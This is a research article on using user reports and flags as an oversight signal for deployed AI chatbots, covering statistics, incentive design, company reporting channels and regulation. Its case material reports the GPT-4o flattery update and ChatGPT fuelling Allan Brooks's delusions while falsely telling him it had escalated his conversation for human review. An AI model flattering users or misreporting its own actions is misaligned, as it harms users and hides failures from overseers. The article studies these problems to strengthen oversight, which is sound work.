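# Eliciting honest user reports as an oversight signal for deployed AI systems

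## What a user report is and when it can be trusted

A user report, or flag, is a user's statement that a particular output or behaviour of an AI system was wrong or harmful. The simplest is a click on the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer, and fuller reports add a written explanation or a transcript of the conversation. The developer, a hospital that bought the system, or a regulator can collect these reports. The reporter need not be the person using the system. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general scheme for gathering and combining reports, including from others who may have something to report, such as a chatbot user's family or a patient whose doctor uses an AI note-taker.

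Users run into failures that a developer's own tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The pre-release tests had generally looked good, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users complained on social media, and within days the company withdrew the update. Users' posts also reveal less famous problems. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) draws on 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms and describes kinds of harm that experts' lists leave out.

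An oversight signal is information about a system's behaviour that is reliable enough to trigger investigation, correction or retraining. User complaints alone don't yet meet that standard. Reporters can be careless, mistaken or dishonest, and the developer usually has the ground truth, a trusted judgement of whether the output was harmful, for only a few reports.

### Votes, alerts and audits

Three other sources of information resemble user reports but behave differently. One is the preference vote. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and then picks the better answer, calls it a draw or presses a button marked "both are bad". A vote for one answer doesn't mean it was good, since a person can prefer the less harmful of two harmful answers. Only a "both are bad" vote resembles a flag, and it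 doesn't include a reason. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) adds that preference votes favour answers that seem helpful and only weakly reward correctness, honesty and safety.

An automated monitor's alert comes from software that reads conversations. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, and then assess whether the assistant had caused it. In such conversations the assistant was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models, and users seemed unaware of some of the failures. The method can also miss failures. One user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, ran the code and lost all the data. Sheahan thinks this failure would have been hard to detect without the user's complaint.

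An experiment by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, is consistent with this. They planted errors in good answers and had models repair them, with and without simulated user feedback. For cases where only the repair with feedback had worked, they asked a strong AI judge to pick the better answer. The judge picked the successful repair 81% of the time when a small model had made it, but only 55% of the time when a large model had.

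An expert audit examines a system in the most depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor can interview staff and inspect training processes, while a user sees what the system did to her. But an audit's conclusions can be out of date within days or weeks, and users observe the system continuously.

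### What one flag is worth

Suppose that 5% of a system's outputs are harmful, and that a careful reader judges any output correctly 90% of the time, independently of other readers. Out of 10,000 outputs, 500 are harmful and the reader flags 450 of them. The other 9,500 are harmless, and she flags 950 of those by mistake. That makes 1,400 flags, or 14% of all outputs, and only 450 of them are right:

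0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

The reader has done nothing wrong. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones 19 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group produces more flags than a high success rate on the small one. More readers help a great deal:

| Readers who all flag | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs | Share of flagged outputs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
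| One | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Two | 405 | 95 | 81% |
| Three | about 365 | about 10 | 97% |

The odds that the output is harmful start at 1 to 19. Each flag multiplies those odds by 9, because a reader is nine times as likely to flag a harmful output as a harmless one.

A 5% failure rate is high for serious harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, found severe "reality distortion potential", such as confirming a user's delusions, in 0.076% of conversations. If readers are again right 90% of the time, a single flag for a harm that rare would be correct about 0.7% of the time, and three independent flags on the same conversation would be correct about 36% of the time.

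The multiplication by 9 is also valid only if users judge the output independently. If Ana flags an output and Ben sees her flag and copies it, their two flags provide no more evidence than one, and the figure stays at 32%. If Ben copies half the time and judges for himself the other half, two flags are right 45% of the time, compared with 81% when he always judges for himself.

Readers' judgments may not be independent even if the readers never meet. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students grading each other's essays, where every grader can see the same length, formatting and grammar mistakes at a glance. An alarming medical term in a correct answer could similarly mislead every reader. Suppose 2% of harmless outputs, 190 in all, contain something that makes every reader flag them, and each reader's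 overall error rate is still 10%. An output flagged by three out of three readers is then harmful 65% of the time, and one flagged by four out of four is harmful 63% of the time. Adding readers doesn't filter out the 190 misleading outputs, because every reader flags them, and each extra reader misses a few more of the harmful ones.

### What reports are for

Whether 32% is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. If it only sends a case to a human reviewer, 32% is plenty, because she finds real harm in about one flagged case in three, compared with one in twenty when she picks cases at random. The constraint is her time. For the harm with a 0.076% base rate, she would have to open nearly 150 flagged cases to find a real one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about government systems for reporting AI incidents, where reports have to be reliable enough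 to justify the cost of processing them.

Individual mistakes matter less when estimating how often a failure occurs, because a developer who knows the readers' error rates can correct for them. Subtracting the 10% false-alarm rate from the 14% flagged and dividing by 0.8 gives the true rate of 5%. But the estimate will be wrong if the error rates change and the developer still uses the old ones. If accuracy slips from 90% to 88%, flags rise to 15.8% and the corrected estimate rises to about 7%, even though the system hasn't changed.

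A rise in complaints doesn't necessarily mean that a system is failing more often. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. In the fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose within the same voter over time, so newcomers with higher standards cannot be the whole explanation. Nearly all models showed this drift, and correcting with votes on other unchanged models removed most of it, which suggests keeping an old model in circulation as a baseline.

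To justify a rollback (returning to an earlier version of the system), the developer needs evidence that something changed. Reporting errors that stay constant cancel out when the developer compares the weeks before and after a release. If the share of harmful outputs rose from 5% to 10%, for example, flags would go from 14% to 18%. That rise is easy to detect with enough reports, but a coordinated group sending false reports could also produce it. Since a rollback affects every user, the developer needs to check that the reporters are separate people and that the rise began with the release. But it can't wait for certainty, because users remain exposed to harmful outputs while it checks.

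User reports need to be most reliable when they are used for training, because the system learns from them in bulk and nobody looks at each one. Random errors partly cancel out, but the model learns the systematic ones. The GPT-4o update, for example, added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but concluded that user feedback had probably amplified the model's flattery.

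Even accurate feedback can mislead if it is applied to every user. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real corrective feedback, and it classed only 47.9% as applying to everyone who asks the same question. For example, someone who requests a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has honestly reported her own preference, but others who ask for a pasta recipe may not share it.

### Notice, bother, judge, say

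The reader in the example examines every output and reports her verdict. Real users have to notice the failure, take the trouble to report it, judge it carefully and say what they believe. They can fail at any one of these even if they do the rest.

Users often don't notice the behavior they would need to report. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 participants worked with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other, and half of them noticed no difference. In the Claude study's data from over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those in which the user had visibly come to believe something false because of the assistant got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was much lower when users had acted on its advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. Because the ratings cover whole conversations, we can't tell which answers users liked or disliked. Still,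 flags seem reasonably good at detecting harms that people come to regret, but poor at detecting harms that involve persuading them of something false.

Users' general wariness of AI doesn't settle whether their reports can be trusted. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of these, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time. The checking figure is self-reported, but some users do check well. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who caught flattery by asking about things they already knew or by posing as somebody else.

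Most users who notice a problem don't report it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 Google developers who used an AI coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The developers rated about 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. Explaining a complaint is harder than giving a rating, and a participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026) said that "explaining why [a response is wrong] is hard".

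With millions of users, a low reporting rate alone would be tolerable, but the users who file reports aren't a random sample. In the running example, if people who flag real harm are five times as likely to file a report as people who flag by mistake, a report is right 70% of the time instead of 32%. If the people who flag by mistake are five times as likely to file, it is right 9% of the time. A developer who sees only the filed reports can't tell which case applies.

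The 90% accuracy is also generous for difficult material. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a result in which medical trainees detected false AI statements with 55% accuracy. If that figure held for both harmful and harmless outputs, one flag would raise the chance of harm from 5% to 6%, and three independent flags would raise it to about 9%. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) recognised fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible. Users can also mistake good answers for bad ones, and Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer she doesn't understand.

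Finally, a person may know an output is fine and flag it anyway, out of a grudge or to hurt a competitor. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes research in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million were enough to change the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking. Rankings of closely matched models can change easily, so the number doesn't apply directly to flags, but the result shows that a large volume of honest responses does little to protect a count from manipulation.

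Rewards can encourage people to report, to take care and to be honest. They help much less when people don't notice a problem. Payment can get a user to spend an hour checking an AI's answer, but she won't report an error if she still believes the answer is true.

### Signals, beliefs and scores

The theory of honest reporting comes from economics. In that theory, a *private signal* is what a reporter learns by examining an output. The mechanism, meaning the rules for collecting and rewarding reports, has no direct access to this signal. In the example, the signal is either "looks harmful" or "looks fine". Gao and colleagues distinguish an informative signal, which takes effort to obtain, from one that takes no effort and may be unrelated to quality, such as an essay's length.

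A reader's *prior belief* is what she thinks before she looks at the output, here a 5% chance of harm. Her *posterior belief* is what she thinks afterwards, which is a 32% chance of harm if the output looked harmful and 0.6% if it looked fine. So a reader who knows the base rate should think an output is probably harmless even when it looks harmful. If the developer pays her for each correct verdict, she does best to answer "fine" every time, which is right 95% of the time, while reporting her signal (how the output looked to her) is right only 90% of the time. Asking people "what they believe" is therefore ambiguous unless the mechanism specifies whether they should report their signal or their conclusion.

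The signal also changes how likely she thinks another reader is to flag the output. Her estimate is 14% before she looks, 36% after she sees apparent harm, and 10% after she sees nothing wrong.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. Suppose the developer pays two readers whenever their answers match. If each expects the other always to say "fine", each does best to say "fine" too, without reading anything. This is an *uninformative equilibrium* because the reports don't depend on what anyone learned. Honest reporting isn't an equilibrium under this payment, because a reader who saw harm expects an honest partner to flag only 36% of the time and so earns more by saying "fine".

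A *proper scoring rule* pays for a stated probability so that no other statement earns more on average than the person's real belief. Let p be the stated chance of harm, and let x be 1 if the output proves harmful and 0 if not. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (p − x)². For a reader whose real belief is q, the average payment is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². Only the last term depends on what she states, and it is zero exactly when p equals q. If her belief is 32%, she earns 0.78 on average by stating it and 0.68 by stating zero. Small changes to the formula can remove the incentive to be honest. A rule that pays 1 minus the absolute difference between p and x gives her an average of 0.56 for honesty and 0.68 for stating zero, so she would hide her suspicion.

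The developer needs x to pay anyone this way, but x is the ground truth it mostly lacks. Peer prediction, a family of rules that score reporters against one another, uses another reader's report in place of x. This is possible because a reader's own signal changes what she expects that report to be.

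## How reports about AI systems are collected and reviewed

To report an answer in ChatGPT, a user taps the thumbs-down button under it, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. OpenAI lists separate steps for reporting an advertisement, a conversation someone else has shared, or a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT built by a user). Anthropic says the thumbs-down button also starts the reporting process in Claude. Both companies also take reports outside the chat window. OpenAI has a web form, *Report Content*, where people can provide links and further information and state that they think the content is illegal. Anthropic asks people to email it about safety issues, with enough detail for its staff to replicate the problem.

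The thumbs-down button therefore collects both quality ratings and safety reports. A user who taps it and stops there has sent only a bad rating, just like someone who found the answer too long. To make it a safety report, she also has to pick a category that fits her complaint. "Safety or Legal concern" clearly fits instructions for self-harm, but a user whose chatbot has agreed with everything she said for a month might not think to choose it.

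### What the company receives

A complaint that a chatbot "lied" is of little use without the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a Claude user rates an answer, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may use it for research and training. A reviewer can then see how a failure developed over many turns. But the stored data leaves out raw content from connectors, which let Claude read files in services such as Google Drive. If Claude misreads a contract in a user's Drive, the reviewer won't see the contract unless the user pasted its text into the chat, and so may be unable to tell that the answer was wrong.

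Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but removes information that would help staff judge a report. Unless Anthropic replaces the ID with a pseudonym, staff can't tell whether forty complaints came from forty people or from one. They also can't give more weight to someone whose earlier reports proved right.

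Users who report a problem hand over a conversation that the company might otherwise have left alone. Anthropic doesn't train on its commercial customers' chats by default, but it may do so once they send feedback through the feedback button. People who report content to the French developer Mistral give it the right to access their input and the model's output to improve its services, according to Mistral's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* A lawyer who finds an invented precedent in a confidential draft may therefore prefer to correct it without reporting it, so complaints probably underrepresent failures in sensitive work.

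### Who reads the reports

Automated systems and "a trained team of experts" review reports about ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, the company may respond to a report by warning or banning an account, stopping someone from sharing content, blocking a search result, restricting a GPT or removing a forum post. It tells the person who made the report about any enforcement "as appropriate".

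Nearly all of these measures act on a user or on something a user made, which suits a platform where people report each other. If ChatGPT's flattering responses lead someone into a delusion, there is no offending account to suspend, and the model needs to change. OpenAI does mention one step in that direction. Its Model Quality team may review reported websites and other content, and add filters so that ChatGPT stops using unreliable sources.

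OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by sending "manifestly unfounded" notices. That should discourage some malicious reports, but the effect depends a lot on how the company interprets "manifestly". Even the careful reader in the earlier example was wrong in about two thirds of her flags. A developer that punished people whenever it rejected most of their flags would drive away careful reporters along with malicious ones.

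The volume of reports is a problem even if every report is honest. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and users report 1% of them. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each report gets through 96 in an eight-hour day, so reading all 100,000 would take more than 1,000 reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes OpenAI's team as "a tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. That article is about monitoring conversations in general, and user reports are only one part of that.

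Software therefore has to decide what people read. In its 2024 transparency report, OpenAI said that the violations that can lead to someone losing their account typically come from manual review, and that internal experts regularly check the reviewers' performance. In a statement about its lawsuit with the *New York Times*, the company said it would build fully automated systems to detect safety problems, and that only serious misuse and critical risks might ever reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". It also plans to encrypt messages so that nobody but the user, not even its own staff, can read them. User reports would then matter more, because users could choose to share conversations that the company couldn't otherwise read.

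### Allan Brooks tries to report ChatGPT

In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Brooks stopped believing these claims after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini, and then tried to warn OpenAI.

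Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. He writes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) that when Brooks told ChatGPT the matter needed reporting to OpenAI, it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". A few hours later Brooks asked for an update, and it told him that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Both claims were false, because ChatGPT cannot send a conversation for human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged one. Adler found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added this ability since he left, and the company confirmed that it hadn't.

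A false confirmation like this can suppress a real report. Brooks was suspicious and also wrote to OpenAI's support team, but a more trusting user would have stopped there, and OpenAI would never have known about the complaint. Adler mentions another distressed user who believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering full transcripts. After some exchanges with an automated screener, he got a reply about changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it stored. He answered that his report was serious and asked for the Trust & Safety or legal team. The next reply explained that chatbots can hallucinate and encouraged him to use the thumbs-down button. He wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and again OpenAI didn't engage with the details.

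He had noticed the failure, reported it and supplied the evidence, so a reward for honest reporting would not have improved his report. OpenAI needed a reader who could recognise its importance and pass it on. Reading the full transcript of a million words would have taken about 67 hours at 250 words a minute, but his emails alone contained enough to justify escalation.

Software could have found the relevant passages. Adler ran the transcript through classifiers, programs that label text, which OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. They labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness, according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His test shows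 that OpenAI had suitable tools, but not that anyone at the company saw a warning and ignored it, because he ran the classifiers afterwards and, as Landymore notes, OpenAI hadn't said whether it was using them. The percentages would also be easier to interpret alongside figures for ordinary conversations, since a chatbot may agree with nearly everything a contented user says.

OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the system responds to people in distress.

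Two months before Brooks's conversation, OpenAI's leaders had received a similar warning in a much less formal way. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and that Altman asked colleagues to look into it. These people were delighted with ChatGPT and would have had no reason to press thumbs-down. Their emails were useful because someone with authority read them and found them strange.

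### Rules that require a reporting channel

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires many AI apps in Google Play, its app store for Android phones, to let users flag offensive content without leaving the app. Google is less strict about how developers use the reports, saying they "should" use them to improve filtering and moderation. The policy covers chatbots and apps that create images, voices or video. It exempts apps that only summarise documents, and productivity apps where AI improves an existing feature, such as suggested email drafts. Exempt apps can also do harm, for example if a summary of a medical letter gets the dose wrong, but the policy focuses on offensive content rather than such errors.

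In the European Union, Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users send a company a notice of illegal content, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* points them to a form for doing so. A notice must be in good faith and contain enough substance to support the claim. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) points out that users therefore have to translate what they saw into legal categories and reasons. This is already hard for a threat or a stolen photograph, and it would have been harder for Brooks, who would have had to identify a law that a chatbot breaks by praising someone's mathematics.

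The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form in September 2025. Its researchers set up an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin, held two conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and separately reported the 20 most harmful answers. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the account received one reply in two weeks. The reply came after seven days, didn't identify which report it answered, and offered no next steps.

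Someone may have read the reports despite the missing replies. All 20 came from one new account on one day, so a reviewer might have treated them as a single case. Still, a teenager in that position would have had no way to know whether anyone had read them, and little reason to file another.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI counted about 185.6 million such users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to the end of September. The company has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

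It is unclear how far those duties extend beyond search. Many ChatGPT conversations never search the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it remains to be seen whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately. They think there is a case for treating it as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess even without a separate designation. They also note that approved researchers will be able to request data to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. Records of how the company handles complaints would seem to qualify, but this will remain uncertain until a researcher requests them.

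Other laws let people take a complaint to a public authority. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers only extreme events, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, so it wouldn't include most of the failures that users see. Article 85 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one way, because anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that enforces it. But a harmful answer isn't necessarily an infringement. Anthropic tells its users in Australia that eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, runs complaint schemes and can investigate.

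### What the published numbers count

The DSA also requires companies to publish figures. OpenAI releases spreadsheets each year with the number of notices it received from the EU, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read them. The company sorts notices by what the reporter alleged, even when its reviewers found a different violation. It closed some without action because the reviewers found no violation. The number of notices in a category therefore doesn't show how many problems of that kind were confirmed.

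The response times also need careful reading, because for some categories OpenAI reports the median of the subcategory medians, without weighting by volume. Suppose a category has three subcategories. One has 9,000 notices with a median of 1 hour, and the others have 10 notices each, with medians of 50 and 100 hours. The published figure would be 50 hours, although OpenAI dealt with about half of all the notices within an hour.

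These figures concern allegations of illegal or prohibited content in one region. They don't measure how often users said that ChatGPT had misled them, or how often a complaint led OpenAI to change the model. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives worldwide totals of other kinds, such as the 126,597 reports that OpenAI itself sent to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. The Google developers who rated 2% of their conversations are a rough guide to how often people rate or report anything, but they were professionals using a coding tool at work.

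### Who should run the reporting system

Dai and colleagues call a reporting system "first-party" if the organisation that operates the AI also administers the reports, as OpenAI does when it collects complaints about ChatGPT. The operator has the most information, since it knows when it released an update and can pull further data to check a complaint. It can also fix the model directly. But it can define the scope of the reporting system too narrowly, or ignore what the reports reveal.

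A developer has some reason to listen to user reports, because users may leave if it doesn't fix what annoys them. That incentive is weaker for harms that users enjoy or fail to notice. Reading reports costs money, and a record of complaints can embarrass the company later by showing what it knew. If only the developer holds the reports, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problems or found some and decided not to act.

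A hospital that buys an AI note-taker can run its own (second-party) reporting system. In an example from Dai and colleagues, clinicians submit the AI's text, their edits to it, and comments. The hospital might then learn that the tool tends to make errors when patients must take medication on a schedule. It can tell the supplier and warn its own staff in the meantime. The edits show exactly what a clinician thought was wrong, even if she had no time to explain. As a customer, the hospital also has influence that a single patient lacks, but it sees only how the tool performs in its own wards.

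A regulator or charity acting as a third party knows almost nothing beyond what people report to it, and it can't change the model. It relies on publicity and the law to exert influence. Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare, a project that gathers pay data from rideshare drivers, had a clearer effect, as its statistics led directly to legislative change.

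Having an outside body run a reporting system doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from the reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. A rule like that would have helped Brooks. Yet Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from patterns in the bureau's database, even though academics have found troubling trends in it. The administrators of VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination, focus more on patterns than on individual reports. They watch for problems that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine and investigate them.

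Both approaches have advocates in AI. Longpre and colleagues (2025) concentrate on flaw disclosure, in which someone who finds a fault documents it for those who can fix it. Dai and colleagues credit them with a thorough legal overview, a classification of current disclosure methods and a sample workflow. Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" for such reports, and Anthropic applies the idea to AI with a form for reporting universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Flaw disclosure works well for failures that a developer can reproduce, because one good report is enough to confirm the problem. It is less suited to a delusion that a user developed over 300 hours of conversation, since nobody can rerun that conversation with the same person.

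Gailmard and colleagues (2025) draw design principles for AI reporting from the reporting systems used in public health and transport. In these systems, an adverse-event report describes what happened to a person after they used a product. A report to VAERS, the US system for vaccines, includes the vaccine, the health problem and demographic details, and the reporter doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused the problem. An equivalent system for AI would let a wife report that her husband had stopped sleeping after weeks of talking to a chatbot, even if she had never seen the transcript. Such reports are easy to make but hard to verify, so the system's administrator needs many of them before it can conclude much. Dai and colleagues know of no public system in mainstream use that collects reports about an AI system to find patterns in them and act on those patterns.

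## From separate complaints to evidence about a system

Many people can see the same fallen tree on a New York street and report it to the city, but usually only one user sees a chatbot conversation. Two people who ask the same question can also get different answers, because the model picks its words partly at random and may draw on a user's earlier chats. Two users therefore rarely judge the same output, so a developer can't simply count how many readers flagged it, as in the earlier calculation.

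A developer can work around this by grouping similar reports, rerunning the reported prompt, or showing the reported answer to more people.

### Grouping similar reports

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, for example, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) grouped comments that doctors in a large US hospital system had typed into one AI medical note-taking app, or scribe. Doctors had commented on 467 of 50,123 consultations (0.93%). Software converted each comment into numbers representing its meaning and sorted the comments into clusters. The researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and sorted the other 390 again. The largest cluster, with 72 comments, was about medication errors such as wrong doses, misspelled drug names and vague instructions for tapering off a drug.

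Grouping complaints works well for establishing that a failure happens at all. Suppose each comment has a 32% chance of being right, like a single flag in the earlier example. If the doctors' mistakes are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one of ten comments about wrong doses is right. But if doctors share a misunderstanding, their mistaken complaints will also form a cluster.

One persistent person can also create a cluster. The second-largest cluster, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine and appears to reflect a single sleep specialist who commented often. Of the 470 doctors, 415 left no comments and one left 151. Counting doctors instead of comments would reduce this problem, but a developer that has stripped user IDs from its reports can't do that. Sorting can also miss problems, as in the first round, when the software didn't assign 148 comments to any cluster, although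 they clearly included safety problems.

The hospital system also surveyed doctors who used scribes, most of which came from other suppliers. Some doctors complained of invented diagnoses, while others said the scribe had reduced their mistakes. Comments about errors don't capture that second group, and a doctor may fix an error without reporting it. Dai, Huang and colleagues therefore treat the comments as evidence that safety problems exist and make no claim about how common those problems are.

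### Running the prompt again

A developer that has the user's prompt can rerun it any number of times to estimate how often the failure happens. If the model fails on that prompt one time in 20, then 20 reruns have a 64% chance of showing the failure at least once, and it takes 59 reruns to raise that chance to 95%. If it fails one time in 1,000, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 reruns. Twenty good answers are therefore weak evidence against a user's complaint. A person or another model also has to judge every new answer.

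Dai and colleagues point out in their general proposal for reporting systems that a report may lack the "state" needed to reproduce a problem. For a chatbot, this state can include the model version, the user's saved memories and any files the chatbot had read. For an AI scribe, it includes the recording of the consultation. With a long conversation, the developer can keep everything up to the user's last message and regenerate only the final answer, but this doesn't test how the conversation reached that point.

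With few enough reports, staff can investigate each one. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes another scribe, Hyperscribe, whose users left just over 100 comments in about three months. The project team linked each comment to an investigation record and sorted the outcomes. Some comments led to software changes. In other cases, the scribe had worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else. In one unresolved case, one patient's data had contaminated another's and the team didn't know why. Failing to reproduce or explain a problem is therefore no reason to dismiss it. But a popular chatbot could receive 100,000 comments a day, while this team had about one a day to investigate.

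### Showing the answer to a panel

The developer can also recreate the situation in the earlier calculation by showing a reported answer to two more people. If both independently agree with the user, the chance that the answer is harmful rises to 97%. Panellists who know that someone has complained may look harder for faults, so the developer should mix in answers that nobody reported. Because the developer chooses who judges each answer, it is harder for someone to get their allies onto a panel than to have them fill in an open reporting form.

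Panels are too slow to check every report, but once reports are grouped, a panel can check a sample from each cluster. By judging a random 50 reports from a cluster of thousands, it can estimate the share that are valid to within about 14 percentage points.

Panels also raise the most serious privacy problem. A user who reports an answer has agreed to let the company read it, but not necessarily strangers. The conversation may also describe a patient, a spouse or a colleague who never agreed to anything. Removing names is not always enough, and removing more can make the answer impossible to judge. To judge the dose a chatbot recommended for a child, for example, the panel needs to know the child's weight.

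The developer could use professionals who have a duty of confidentiality, or ask each reporter for separate permission. Asking is fairer to the reporter but doesn't solve the problem for other people in the conversation. It also biases the sample, because people are most likely to refuse when the conversation is embarrassing. The panel would then see too few conversations about mental health, where a second opinion might matter most.

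### Deciding in advance what a pattern should trigger

Dai and colleagues call their proposal *aggregated individual reporting*. People report specific experiences with a particular system, the administrator combines the reports as they arrive, and certain results lead to action. For ChatGPT, widespread reports of dangerous flattery after an update might trigger a rollback and an inquiry into why internal tests had missed it. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems, which makes them much less useful for deciding when to change a particular one.

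Dai and colleagues' account of the April 2025 flattery episode shows why combining reports matters. They suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter (now X) were a crude way of adding up complaints, which made it obvious that the problem was widespread. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives with ChatGPT-fuelled delusions, but these remained individual stories and led to no comparable response. This explanation is speculative. As they acknowledge, the delusions were probably harder to fix than the flattery, which a rollback could fix quickly.

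VAERS, the US vaccine-reporting system, is a useful precedent because its administrators have long had to act on unverified reports. In July 1999, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described 15 infants who developed a bowel obstruction after receiving RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine. The CDC said the evidence didn't establish that the vaccine was the cause, but it recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants confirmed the risk, and the vaccine came off the market, as Jake Scott recounts in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*.

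Fifteen reports were enough to justify a pause because waiting was risky and the CDC had a way to find out more. The CDC also works with health care organisations on the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which holds medical and vaccination records for about 10 million people a year. *Meningococcal Vaccination*, a set of US vaccine recommendations from 2020, describes VAERS as a way to generate hypotheses that are then evaluated using other sources. A chatbot developer could use its conversation logs as the CDC uses the Datalink, searching them for a reported failure whether or not users had complained. An outside charity that collects reports has no comparable records to search.

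VAERS also lacks reliable figures for how many people received each vaccine, so analysts often compare what share of each vaccine's reports mention a given condition. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about one vaccine mention a particular nerve disorder, compared with 50 of 10,000 reports about other vaccines. The *reporting odds ratio* is (20/980) / (50/9,950), or about 4. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but people who get different vaccines may differ in age and health. *Post-marketing safety profile of meningococcal group B vaccines* gives this as one reason not to read such ratios as measures of risk. A charity could similarly compare the share of complaints about self-harm across chatbots. A developer can do better, because it knows how many conversations took place and can calculate reports per million conversations.

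### Testing reports as they arrive

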